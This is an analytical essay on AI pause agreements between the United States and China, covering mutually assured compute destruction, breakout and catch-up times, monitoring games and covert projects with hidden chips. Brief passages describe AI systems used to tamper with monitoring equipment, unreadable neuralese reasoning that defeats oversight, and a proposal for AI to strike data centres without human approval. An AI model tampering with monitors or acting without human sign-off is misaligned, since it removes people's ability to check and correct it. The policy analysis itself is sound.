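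### Mutually assured compute destruction

Under Plan A's protection, called mutually assured compute destruction (MACD), each side could destroy or disable the data centres the other had built since the deal. If the deal broke down, both would return to roughly the computing power they had before it, and an intelligence explosion would take about as long as it would have then.

Kokotajlo describes two ways to do this and would use both. Manufacturers could design new chips to stop working unless they regularly received a code from the rival country. The United States could also build its new data centres in Mongolia, and China its new ones in Canada, where the other side could seize them. The staff would presumably destroy the chips before they were seized, which would work just as well. Kokotajlo prefers sites abroad because a missile strike on data centres in Northern Virginia could start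 a world war.

In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed a related form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance. They emphasise that sabotage is already easy. Under MACD, by contrast, both governments would agree in advance to make their own data centres easy to destroy.

Nearly all the chips would have to be destroyed. If the stock has grown 10,000-fold, destroying 99% of it leaves 100 times the original amount, which on the fivefold assumption is enough to finish a one-year explosion in about 15 days. Returning to the original amount would require destroying 99.99%. In 2033, after 100-fold growth, destroying 99% would be enough.

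Davidson raises three objections to MACD. One is that detection might be too slow. If discovering a violation took three days, a fifth of a 15-day explosion would have passed, and a 14-hour one would already be over. Kokotajlo expects faster detection because Plan A would require frontier data centres to publish logs of their research in real time, which rival companies and foreign governments could read. Monthly audits, by contrast, would leave a month in which to cheat. But the logs are useful only if they are genuine, and Davidson worries that a violator could use millions of expert-level AI systems to find weaknesses in the monitoring equipment and tamper with it. He suggests that every country should train its AI systems to refuse such work.

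He also doubts that the other side could destroy the chips in time. A government planning to cheat could secretly disable the shutdown mechanisms in its chips and prepare to fly in troops to defend its data centres. Keeping a country's armed forces well away from the sites would reduce that danger. A third power would make the deal harder to enforce. If Europe caught up, it would presumably put some of its data centres within reach of the United States and some within reach of China. The United States could not then destroy all of Europe's chips without China's help, and would have no defence if China and Europe broke the deal together.

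Davidson worries most about whether any government would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to provoke retaliation, but under MACD the same fear discourages a government from punishing a violation. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or it could keep them and join the race. Retaliating would also put China further behind in that race. Both countries would be left with some chips in storage, in proportion to their holdings before the deal, so China's computing power would fall from about half of America's to about a tenth.

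The other side would have to destroy the violator's chip factories and robots as well as its data centres, because a violator that kept its chip factories could quickly rebuild, and one that kept its robots could quickly build new factories. Davidson writes that by then these factories and robots would make up most of the physical economy. He points out that Nvidia has already persuaded the US government to remove export controls on its chips, and he expects far greater resistance to destroying an economy.

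Kokotajlo agrees that the damage would be enormous and considers this an advantage. A less damaging way to destroy chips would tempt governments to use it in trade disputes, whereas this one would be worth using only against something even worse, such as a rival about to seize control of the world. He admits that it could fail in a less clear-cut case. For example, if several years of safety research have gone well and a new American president approves a rush to superintelligence, other countries may think that it will probably be fine and be too afraid of the damage to act. He argues that the world would still be better off than with no deal, because it would have had several slower years to study the danger.

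That is a reasonable defence of Plan A as a whole, but it doesn't address a weakness in MACD. The threat is most credible when governments are sure that disaster is near, and years without a disaster would tend to make them less sure. A critic in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* adds that Plan A describes this stalemate in detail but has no decision procedures.

Davidson suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres when they detect a violation, without waiting for human approval. This would make the threat more credible, but it would also remove the people who might recognise a false alarm.

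### Limiting chips or limiting software

Governments could avoid the problem by banning new chip factories and data centres instead, and letting capability rise slowly through better software. Davidson is unsure which approach is safer but leans towards starting with this one. If the agreement failed, the participants would have to build more chips, which takes much longer than redirecting chips they already own.

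In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's launch post, one commenter calls a similar scheme "Plan A*" and thinks it could gain 15 to 30 years on its own in many cases. A reply ranks it among about five plans that can compete with Plan A. Kokotajlo calls Davidson's alternative "very reasonable" but gives several reasons for preferring more chips.

Safety may require less efficient methods. Many current models reason in written steps (a chain of thought), which people can read to check what the model is doing. Future models may instead reason in internal signals that people cannot read (often called neuralese), because this uses less computing power. If the readable method needed ten times as much computing power, growth at the rate Plan A assumes would supply it in about a year and a half, while with a fixed stock of chips the work would go ten times slower.

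Kokotajlo also suspects that new kinds of AI are riskier than larger versions of familiar ones, because safety techniques that worked on the old design may fail on a new one. Davidson accepts that capability gained through chips is probably safer, but replies that people will eventually need to learn how to align neuralese systems, and that a weaker but readable AI could help with that.

Software is also much easier to steal or leak than a data centre, so progress in the open would help secret projects. Davidson proposes improving security and favouring algorithms that work only at large scale. Developers could also tailor software so closely to the legal projects' hardware that it ran poorly on anything else.

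Even if an agreement limits chips, breakout time still depends on how much software progress it allows. If better methods cut the compute needed for a dangerous system from 10^27 to 10^26 FLOP, the site with 100,000 H100e could build it in 29 days instead of 290. Without better methods, a hundredfold increase in the site's chips would cut the time from 290 days to three.

Davidson and Kokotajlo each say that their preferred approach is easier to reverse. Kokotajlo argues that people can destroy chips but cannot uninvent an algorithm. Davidson replies that a government that limits chips first can build more later, but one that has already built them will be very reluctant to give them up. Kokotajlo is right about what is physically possible, but his argument works only if governments would really destroy their most valuable industry, which is what Davidson doubts about MACD. Unless negotiators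 can make the threat of destruction credible, limiting chips first looks like the safer choice.

### When a pause with growing compute lowers the risk

A faster advance after a pause could even reduce the total danger. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) divides the risk of losing control of AI into two parts. State hazard accumulates each month a model is in use and is higher for stronger models. Step hazard comes with each gain in capability, because nobody yet knows how the stronger model will behave.

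To isolate the effect of computing power, Gan assumes that safety research achieves nothing during the pause or afterwards. A laboratory's compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the laboratory would cover Gan's scale, from automated coding to top-expert AI, in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. If it instead pauses for a year at the start, then goes back to spending half its compute on research, it has four times as much compute and works twice as fast at each level. According to Gan's equations, it then covers the scale in about 11 months, so the twelve-month pause delays the end by only about five months.

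The change in total hazard is

ΔH = hazard added while waiting − hazard avoided by moving faster afterwards

In this example the difference is 0.028 − 0.201 = −0.173, which lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. Waiting adds little risk because the first model is relatively weak, and afterwards the laboratory spends less time with each of the more dangerous models.

If the pause starts later, the saving stays about the same, but the laboratory spends the year with a more dangerous model. A pause that starts at month 12.8 of the 18 leaves the risk unchanged, and any later start increases it. If compute did not grow, a pause in which nobody learned anything would add risk whenever it began.

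This result depends on Gan's assumption that total step hazard is the same however quickly the laboratory advances. An advance made in a single day would then carry as much step hazard as one spread over 18 months, and much less state hazard. The result therefore doesn't fully answer Davidson, whose concern is that a very fast advance is more dangerous because nobody has time to notice a problem and stop.

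Gan acknowledges this limit and cites Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026), who separate risk that grows with time from risk that grows with progress. If doubling the speed more than doubles the monthly step hazard, a rapid catch-up after a pause could increase the total risk. Gan also reports that Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists a compute overhang among the ways a pause can backfire. Nobody has measured how risk varies with speed, so the model cannot be used to determine whether Davidson is right.

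A laboratory could also spend its extra chips on safety and resume research at its old pace. After a year's pause, an eighth of its compute would do the research that previously took half. Gan considers a case where safety research works about as well as the AI Futures Project's judgments imply and receives more than half of the compute during the pause. If the laboratory then resumes at its original pace, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%. If a similar pause starts six weeks later and the laboratory again puts half its compute into research afterward, the chance is 20%. The slower restart requires a regulator that can still limit this research to an eighth of the laboratory's compute after the pause, which nobody could do if the agreement had collapsed.

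## Whether there is time to detect and answer a violation

Growing chip stocks shorten breakout time, but whether a given breakout time is too short depends on how fast other governments can react. A breakout time of three months would be plenty if they noticed a violation within a week and answered it within another, but even a year would be too short if they needed fourteen months.

The United States has long considered an arms-control treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011). Under this standard, inspectors can miss small violations as long as they find the significant ones early enough.

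Detection alone may not deter anyone. *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (Iklé, 1960), a study for the research organisation RAND, argued that a government will cheat despite the risk of detection unless it fears consequences that outweigh the gain. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) still called that question the fundamental one about compliance. Work on AI agreements often leaves it open. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the enforcement measures in eight proposals, but its analysis stops once inspectors have found a violation.

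### The terms and the condition

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models detection and response together. A leading country and a follower agree to stop making their AI systems more capable, and the follower secretly carries on. The outcome depends on five intervals:

- The raw lead is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now.
- Catch-up time is how long the follower needs to reach the capability at which the leader has stopped.
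- The detection delay runs from the start of the secret advance until the leader knows about it.
- The implementation delay runs from then until the leader's response takes effect.
- The response window is the catch-up time minus the implementation delay.

The leader keeps its lead if

detection delay + implementation delay < catch-up time

If catching up takes twelve months and the implementation delay is two months, the leader has a response window of ten months in which to discover the violation. The leader can be less vigilant when a pause is about to end. If it will restart in three months anyway, the follower has only those three months to exploit.

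Catch-up time is the follower's breakout time, measured to the level at which the leader stopped. The model concerns who is ahead, so that level may or may not be dangerous in itself.

Detecting a violation and answering it both involve more than inspection. Gan cites a 1989 American assessment of START, the US-Soviet treaty on strategic nuclear arms, that distinguished three tasks: collecting information, judging how much the cheating mattered and having countermeasures ready in time. A government could have satellite images of a suspicious building for months before its officials agreed on what they showed. It would then have to decide what to do, and its companies would have to restart their training runs. The complaint that the AI Futures Project's Plan A has no decision procedures is partly about this delay in responding. *AI breakout time* (2026), a proposal for a pause modelled on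 the Iran deal, asks for at least one real year so that slow institutions can react, and concedes that the figure is somewhat arbitrary.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

The AI Futures Project put the American lead over China at about four to eight months in August 2026, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It reasons that much of China's progress comes from American work. Chinese companies use American algorithms and train their models on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation.

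Gan turns this explanation into a formula by dividing the follower's progress into two parts. Its own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, a. Diffusion, the knowledge it takes from the leader, closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, δ. If G is the gap in capability, then after the leader halts

dG/dt = −(a + δG)

The follower moves quickly at first, when it still has a lot to borrow, and slows down as it approaches the leader. If the gap was G₀ at the halt, the equation has the solution

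G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)·e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower draws level when G(t) is zero. Solving for that moment gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a

The quantity u is the ratio of a follower's progress from diffusion to its progress from its own research at the moment of the halt. A follower with u = 4 was getting four-fifths of its progress from the leader.

The same quantities give the raw lead. Before the halt the follower was keeping pace at a speed of a + δG₀, so it was G₀ / (a + δG₀) months behind. Dividing catch-up time by this lead leaves an expression that contains only u:

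T* / raw lead = (1 + u)·ln(1 + u) / u

The ratio is close to 1 for a follower that borrows almost nothing, and it rises as the follower borrows more.

If the lead is six months and the catch-up time is twelve, the ratio of catch-up time to lead is 2. A ratio of 2 requires u ≈ 3.9 and δ ≈ 0.133, so diffusion was providing about 80% of the follower's progress.

The catch-up takes an extra six months because diffusion slows as the gap narrows. Suppose both countries were advancing by one unit a month, with the follower six units behind and getting about 0.8 of its monthly unit from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. If the leader paused, the follower would close the gap in six months at that pace. But diffusion provides only 0.4 units a month once half the gap is closed, and almost nothing just before the follower draws level. The first three units therefore take 3.8 months and the last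 three take 8.2.

Gan takes the twelve-month catch-up time in this calculation from the AI Futures Project's estimate. Nobody has directly measured how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. If the lead were four months and catch-up still took twelve, diffusion would have to provide 94% of that progress, and with an eight-month lead it would have to provide 58%. The formula also leaves out theft of the leader's weights, which would close the gap at once.

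A long catch-up time would weaken a familiar objection to pausing. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Center for American Progress, 2026). If China needed a year to catch up, the United States could pause, find out whether China had paused too, and, if it hadn't, restart before the year was up and the lead was gone.

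### Why the window shrinks when nothing visible changes

Suppose both countries keep the agreement for two years. Neither has improved its model, so the gap in capability is unchanged. But if both have been adding chips, a follower that starts cheating then can do research faster than if it had cheated on the first day.

If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the follower's own research could run twice as fast after one year and four times as fast after two. At those speeds, the constant-speed formula gives a catch-up time of about 8.2 months after one year and 5.1 after two, down from 12. Gan's full model, in which the follower's research also speeds up during the catch-up, gives 8.6 and 5.7 months.

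Doubling every six months means fourfold growth a year, compared with roughly threefold in 2025. At the threefold rate, the constant-speed formula gives a window of 8.9 months after one year and 6.3 months after two. In this model, the window would stop shrinking if the follower's computing power stopped growing.

A fixed deadline for detection therefore becomes too long as the pause goes on. Suppose the parties agree that inspectors must find any violation within twelve months, the time the follower would need to catch up at the start of the pause. If the follower begins cheating at month 12 and inspectors discover it ten months later, they have met the deadline, but the follower caught up more than a month before the discovery. Gan suggests a deadline that gets shorter over time, or an earlier date for ending the pause.

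### Monitoring that deters and that both sides will pay for

Even with a long window, a country might cheat if it expected inspectors to miss the violation. Gan treats this as a game between two governments. They agree on a level of monitoring, each pays for it, and each then secretly chooses whether to pause or advance. If only one advances and inspectors find out within the window, the other restarts and the two race openly. If inspectors find out too late or not at all, the breakout succeeds.

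Each government attaches a value to each outcome, before paying for monitoring:

| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It breaks out and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival breaks out | 0.6 |

To get these figures, Gan gives survival a value of 1 and strategic control over the outcome a value of 4. The countries share control equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. A mutual pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country.

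Without monitoring, both countries would advance, because each does better by advancing whether the other waits (3.2 instead of 2.5) or advances (1.0 instead of 0.6). With monitoring, the threat to restart is credible, because a government that discovers cheating would choose to race and get 1.0 rather than keep waiting and get 0.6. Mutually assured compute destruction is more difficult because a government would have to wreck its own economy to punish the violator.

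If inspectors find secret programmes at an average rate of m a month, the chance that they find one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating stops being worthwhile when

m ≥ ξ / w, where ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383

With a twelve-month window, the monthly detection rate m must be at least 0.032. At that rate inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a secret programme, so fairly weak monitoring is enough at the start. Halving the window doubles the required detection rate.

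The governments also have to consider the monitoring worthwhile. In Gan's example, monitoring at rate m lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Before monitoring is counted, a mutual pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or about 0.056. The required rate reaches that limit at month 18.9 of the pause, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months.

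| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Required monitoring rate | Value of pausing after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, enough inspectors could still deter cheating. But paying for them would leave a government with a payoff of 0.70, less than the 1.0 it expects from a race, so the agreement fails.

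The date depends heavily on how much monitoring costs and how quickly the injured country can respond. The next table gives the last month at which Gan's example supports an agreement planned to last 36 months.

| Cost of monitoring | No implementation delay | One month | Two months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 31.8 | 30.6 | 25.4 |
| Baseline | 18.9 | 14.8 | 10.9 |
| Double the baseline | never | never | never |

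At half the cost, the danger the game describes has passed after month 31.8, because the pause will end before a cheating follower could catch up. That date therefore does not mark a breakdown. At double the cost, governments would need a window of 13.8 months for the agreement to be worthwhile, but they start with only twelve.

In the baseline case, each month of implementation delay shortens the agreement by about four months. Governments could save that time with little effort by deciding beforehand what evidence would justify a restart and who may order it.

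### Cheating that does not pay but usually works

At the minimum level of monitoring, inspectors have only a 32% chance of finding a violation in time, so a country that cheated would succeed about 68% of the time. It still has no reason to cheat, because the expected value of cheating is 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0 ≈ 2.5, the same as for complying. The chance of success stays at 68% throughout the pause because the required monitoring rises as the time available for detection shrinks.

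This is little comfort if a government misjudges its chances or values control more than Gan assumes. Cutting the chance of a successful breakout to 10% in the first month would require a monitoring rate of ln(10) ÷ 12 ≈ 0.19, six times the minimum. That would cost each country about 5.2 for a gain of 1.5, so the cost of monitoring would have to fall by more than two-thirds before countries would accept it.

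The AI Futures Project is much more optimistic about its Plan A scenario, giving a covert project less than a 10% chance of success. Projects that stay hidden but make too little progress count as failures in that estimate. The forecast is also for one elaborate inspection system, whereas Gan's 68% assumes governments buy the cheapest monitoring that deters violations.

The governments in Gan's model need this much monitoring partly because the penalty for a violation is so mild. If inspectors catch a country violating the agreement, it ends up in the race it would have faced without one, so it loses only the benefits of the pause. Iklé distinguished responses that merely restore the situation without an agreement from those that go further, and Gan models only the first kind. If further penalties reduced the violator's value from 1.0 to zero, the required chance of detection would fall from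 32% to 22% under the same equations, and the agreement would last until about month 30. The injured government would have to be willing to impose those penalties, which may harm it too.

Failed cheating may also leave a cheater better off than Gan assumes. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objects that China might sign Plan A and run a covert project just to slow America down, and would benefit overall even if the project failed. If the American delay raised the value of failed cheating from 1.0 to 1.5, the required chance of detection would be 41%, and the agreement would last only until about month 8.

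### Rivals that are nearly equal

In the main example, the follower depends on the leader for 81% of its progress, which gives the leader most of its time. Gan also considers a follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader and borrows nothing from it. This follower catches up in 4.4 months rather than six because it has more compute than the leader had when making the same progress. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. No agreement can start at the baseline cost, but one can at half that cost.

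A follower between these cases, with 41% of its progress from diffusion, catches up in 7.6 months at the start, and the agreement lasts until month 2.5. Export controls and better security could therefore lengthen or shorten the window, depending on how the follower reacts. Halving the rate of diffusion lengthens catch-up from 12 to 14.9 months if the follower's own research stays the same. If the follower replaces the lost progress with more research of its own, as in this example, catch-up takes only 7.6 months.

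If two countries have equal capability, either would be ahead as soon as it cheated, so Gan asks how large a lead would be decisive. If a decisive lead takes the progress that a developer at full speed would make in the first twelve months after automating machine learning engineering, the agreement can last until month 12.4. If six months of that progress is enough, the two countries would not both accept any agreement.

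The same calculation applies when the leader cheats. In Gan's main example, the follower has a fixed twelve months to respond to, say, a secret American programme, although growing compute would speed up that programme too. If twelve months of full-speed progress would make the leader's advantage decisive, the follower's time to respond shrinks faster than the leader's, and the agreement again ends at month 12.4 instead of 18.9.

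### Adding safety research to the agreement

Governments could also make a pause last longer by making it more valuable. Gan considers an agreement that requires the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, verified by inspectors. In the simulation, this lowers the chance of catastrophe over a compliant 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%, a cut of about 32%.

Gan applies the same proportional cut to the game, which lowers the chance of catastrophe under a mutual pause from 10% to 6.8% and raises the value of cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6. This makes cheating slightly less tempting and lets both governments spend slightly more on monitoring, so they need a window of 5.4 months instead of 6.9. The agreement lasts until month 25.5.

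Checking the safety programme would add to the cost of monitoring, but the agreement would still last longer than before if the total cost rose by less than 27%. This assumes that a violator goes back to its old safety programme, so that only cooperation becomes safer. If the research remained useful after a breakout, racing would also become safer and the gain would be smaller.

### How far to trust the dates

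Gan presents the numbers as an illustration and writes that there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control. Modest changes to the stakes change the dates substantially. If the leader would win 55% of the control in an open race instead of 50%, the follower has less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement ends at month 10.8. At 60%, it ends at month 2.9.

The game also assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe in an open race, compared with 80% in Gan's own simulation. At 80%, a leader that discovered cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes racing less dangerous, and the leader's threat to race becomes credible after about six months. An agreement at the baseline cost then works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. But if full-speed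 development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, governments gain so little from a pause that at the baseline cost the agreement lasts only a few days.

The 75% and the 18 months that Gan allows for development at full speed both come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them "for the sake of example". The 18 months matter little, since doubling them moves the end of the agreement only from month 18.9 to 19.1. The catch-up time matters more, because all the later windows start from it. Barnett and Scher's list of open research questions in AI governance includes how long an actor would need to reach a given capability from different starting points.

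A larger problem is that the follower may gain little by catching up. In Gan's model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader after twelve months. Once ahead, it can no longer borrow from the leader, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's speed. Even if the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, it reaches top-expert AI first, at month 39.6. The follower's breakout is decisive only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example because the follower can exploit it militarily before the leader recovers. If all that matters is who reaches top-expert AI first, this follower cannot win by cheating, and the leader has far more time than the response window suggests.

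The benefits of a pause also depend on what happens at that milestone. With a two-year mutual pause, the simulated chance of catastrophe is 7% if the first country to reach it can end the danger from the other's programme, for instance through a defensive intervention, and 79% if both programmes run to completion. In a race without a pause, the chances are 80% and 99%.

The finding that the window shrinks is much firmer than any of the dates. A follower that starts from the same place with more compute moves faster at every stage, so it arrives sooner. This argument requires only that the follower does some research of its own and that its computing power keeps growing. The dates, by contrast, depend on the value of survival and the price of monitoring, and in Gan's variants they range from the end of a three-year pause to never.

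Gan also assumes that the follower secretly runs its entire national programme, which probably makes the window look too short. A programme that large would be hard to hide from inspectors who count chips. A secret project with 1% of the country's compute would do its own research at a tenth of the speed and, by the constant-speed formula, would need about 28 months to catch up instead of 12. It would also be harder to find, since detection weakens as sites get smaller, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. Gan uses the same detection rate for every project, so the model leaves out the cheat's choice between speed and concealment.

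## Secret projects with hidden chips

A government that wanted to cheat could leave most of its chips where inspectors could count them and run a covert project on a small hidden stock. The project's breakout time depends on how many chips the government can hide and how much research those chips can support.

### How chips escape a count

An agreement to restrict chips must start by counting the chips that already exist. A government that expected a deal could hide some beforehand. Smugglers may already have moved others to buyers who don't appear in any manufacturer's records, and companies could run legally bought chips at undeclared sites. Newly made chips are easier to track. Astral Codex Ten explains that under Plan A, auditors in the factories would check that every new chip went to a monitored data centre.

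In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, the blogger josefely (2026) divides verification methods into unilateral and bilateral ones. A government working alone can study sales records, satellite images and electricity use, and it can recruit spies. Bilateral methods, such as inspections, need the other side's consent.

Most AI chips are in data centres that are hard to hide because each uses as much electricity as a power plant produces. Plan A relies on the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC to find the rest, but those records identify the first buyer, who may have passed the chips on.

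Ordinary computers are a poor substitute for hidden AI chips. Hundreds of small chips wired together are much slower than their combined arithmetic speed, because of delays between them and limits on memory. Inspectors can therefore ignore laptops and phones and concentrate on a few kinds of expensive hardware, such as the H100, which costs about $40,000 according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*.

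### How much a country could hide

Plan A estimates that a competent Chinese effort that began diverting chips a year before the deal could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. American officials might still have suspicions. The estimate assumes that the United States carries out its own part competently.

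The scenario has about 200 million H100e in the world at the start of 2029, so the interval is roughly 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e. One reader gives the authors' median as 1.5 million. An author replied that this figure does not yet allow for the chance that the United States finds the project later. The scenario branch that follows a covert project assumes a smaller hidden stock of about 500,000 H100e. Astral Codex Ten uses a rounder figure, with inspectors missing 1.5% of all chips.

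A stock of 500,000 H100e, or 0.25% of the world's chips, is six times the size of Huawei's data centre at Horinger and would need about half a gigawatt of electricity at current ratios. At 40% utilisation, it could finish a training run of 10^27 FLOP in 58 days. If a single run of that size can produce the dangerous system, hiding this many chips is enough for a breakout time of about two months.

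### Why superintelligence might take more than a decade

A small stock of chips is a much greater handicap for building superintelligence, which would probably take far more than one training run. Astral Codex Ten reports a calculation by the Plan A team that a covert project with the missing 1.5% would need "somewhere north of a decade" to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

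One reader was baffled that the covert project in the scenario would need more than ten years to do about one year of work. By the reader's count, the project reaches top-expert AI in about 2043 and superintelligence in about 2044. Yet the pause takes full effect in early 2030, only about a year before an unrestricted race would have produced superintelligence.

An author replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and that the project has very little. About half of the world's 200 million H100e would be doing AI research at that point, 200 times the project's 500,000. In Gan's equation, research with 1/200 of the compute is about 14 times slower, so a year's work would take 14 years. If research speed instead rises fivefold with every tenfold increase in compute, as Davidson assumed in criticising Plan A, the same work would take 41 years.

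The table applies both assumptions to several hidden stocks. The last row goes beyond the authors' interval.

| Hidden stock (H100e) | Share of 200 million | Training run of 10^27 FLOP | One year of world research, Gan's equation | One year of world research, fivefold assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 145 days | 22 years | 77 years |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 58 days | 14 years | 41 years |
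| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 19 days | 8 years | 19 years |
| 2.8 million | 1.4% | 10 days | 6 years | 12 years |
| 6 million | 3% | 5 days | 4 years | 7 years |

This arithmetic is much simpler than the paper's model, but it shows how much "more than a decade" depends on the size of the stock. A project at the top of the paper's interval would need only six years under Gan's equation.

Comparing a secret project with the whole world's research also makes the pause look more effective than it would be. Rival companies repeat much of one another's work, and the winner of an open race would reach dangerous AI mostly with its own chips. If the leading company had a tenth of the world's research compute, a secret project with 500,000 H100e could do one year of that company's work in about four and a half years under Gan's equation, or eight years under the fivefold assumption.

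Chip failures also favour the pause. A participant in the discussion of Plan A believes that most AI chips break after about five years of use. If so, a secret project lasting 14 years would have to replace all its chips more than once while auditors watched the factories.

A long project also gives inspectors more time to find it. The minimum monitoring in Gan's main example has a 32% chance of finding a secret programme within a year. At the same monthly rate, the chance over 14 years is more than 99%. If a small project were ten times harder to find, the 14-year chance would fall to about 40%, which is too low to rely on.

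Plan A predicts that the search for covert projects will improve. One author writes that by 2040, lie detectors and tools that check what AI systems are doing without exposing private data would make the governments very confident that no covert project existed. Without those tools, the author still thinks inspectors would very likely find a project of that size, but is less sure. The team says its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario and remain substantially uncertain.

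### Methods that reach the hidden project

A covert project in a hidden data centre can use other people's discoveries. The AI Futures Project's Plan A would make these easy to get, because companies would publish their research.

The authors accept that new methods will immediately reach any covert project. This is one of their main reasons for letting legal projects advance by using more chips, since a covert project cannot copy chips.

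Like Davidson, they would also steer legal research towards methods that are hard to copy. One example is a huge library of practice tasks for AI systems, which would not fit in a short paper.

One critic doubts that regulators could control research on AI methods. A company might publish a vague paper about a harmless-looking improvement, and by the time officials understood its importance, rivals in several countries would have copied it. The critic thinks such rules could at most halve the pace of progress in methods, and is much more confident that governments could control chips and factories, which are physical.

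The hidden staff could also rediscover methods that the agreement had banned. When a reader raised this objection, the authors replied that methods spread to covert projects anyway, while computing power does not. This reply does not address the banned methods. A rule against using a dangerous algorithm binds only the projects that inspectors can see, so a covert project could have better methods than those projects despite being far behind in chips.

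Research on methods also needs chips, which limits rediscovery. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's launch post estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale or computing power. If that is right, a project with 500,000 H100e would find new methods slowly and get little use out of many of them.

Another commenter there expects researchers to find an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. A separate objection starts from an estimate that a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, roughly the same as one H100. By that estimate, a stock of 1.5 million H100e would have the raw processing power of more than a million brains. Nobody knows how to write software as efficient as the brain, but if someone learned how, the slowdowns in the table would no longer apply, and the covert project would need only enough chips to run that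 software.

The commenter who fears such an algorithm proposes to stop researchers from publishing, and to place Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. A reply points out that both governments, the two actors best able to build covert projects, would then learn of the algorithm, and each could run it without the other knowing. One Plan A author adds that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI, but is open to them if there is enough political support. Secrecy would help by keeping the algorithm from smaller groups, but it wouldn't stop the violators of most concern in Plan A.

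### A deal signed late

The slowdown multiplies the time needed for the remaining work, so a covert project that starts closer to the endpoint finishes sooner. In the scenario, the two governments begin their deal about a year before AI systems can automate coding. One author says covert projects look manageable from that starting point but would be "much more worrying" if the deal came at automated coding or later.

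In Gan's timetable, a developer at full speed covers the second half of the way from automated coding to top-expert AI in three months. If a pause began at the halfway point, a project working 14 times more slowly would need about three and a half years to finish. It would need 14 months if the pause began when a developer at full speed was one month away from top-expert AI.

Those figures assume that the covert project starts with a model as good as the leader's. A project that had to build one first would take longer. But the size of the hidden stock matters less as the starting model gets closer to the endpoint. When the two are close, a count that found 98.5% of the chips might gain little more than a year.

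### A hidden stock when everyone else has few chips

A covert project's advantage also depends on how much computing power other countries have. Some critics of Plan A would dismantle the supply chain for advanced chips instead of letting legal computing power grow. One Plan A author thinks this could be as good or better, but worries about a project with 100,000 hidden chips. Such a project would have little strategic value under Plan A, because legal computing power would be so much greater, but in a world that had given up advanced chips, it might by 2040 be the only project a few years from automating AI research.

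A critic answers that the hidden project would have fewer resources in a world without the supply chain. Under Plan A, a secretly built AI could help its owners seize a few percent of the legal data centres and connect to an existing robot economy. Without the supply chain, its owners would have to build factories and robots first, and other governments would probably see them doing it. The critic also puts the chance that spies would discover the project at more than 70%.

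Both arguments are plausible, but the critic's argument depends on a slow, visible industrial build-up after the breakthrough. A covert project that aimed only to get help with a mass-casualty weapon would not need that build-up.

### Countries outside the agreement

A country that doesn't sign an agreement has no duty under it to declare its chips. Barnett and Scher argue that such countries need not undermine the agreement if its members control the supply of advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Countries outside the agreement would then be unable to assemble or rent enough hardware.

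Astral Codex Ten similarly notes, in discussing Plan A, that the few companies that design or make advanced AI chips are all in the United States, China or countries closely tied to one of them. Other countries could join in exchange for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but the plan does not strictly need them.

The argument holds only if the United States and China both take part, because China can design and make its own chips. Even then, it weakens as chips and methods improve. Astral Codex Ten expects that after a few decades a university's computers may be enough to train a dangerous system, at which point any country could hide the hardware it needed.

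### What smuggling shows about hidden chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and smugglers have been evading the rules. This smuggling is the best available evidence of how many chips can be hidden.

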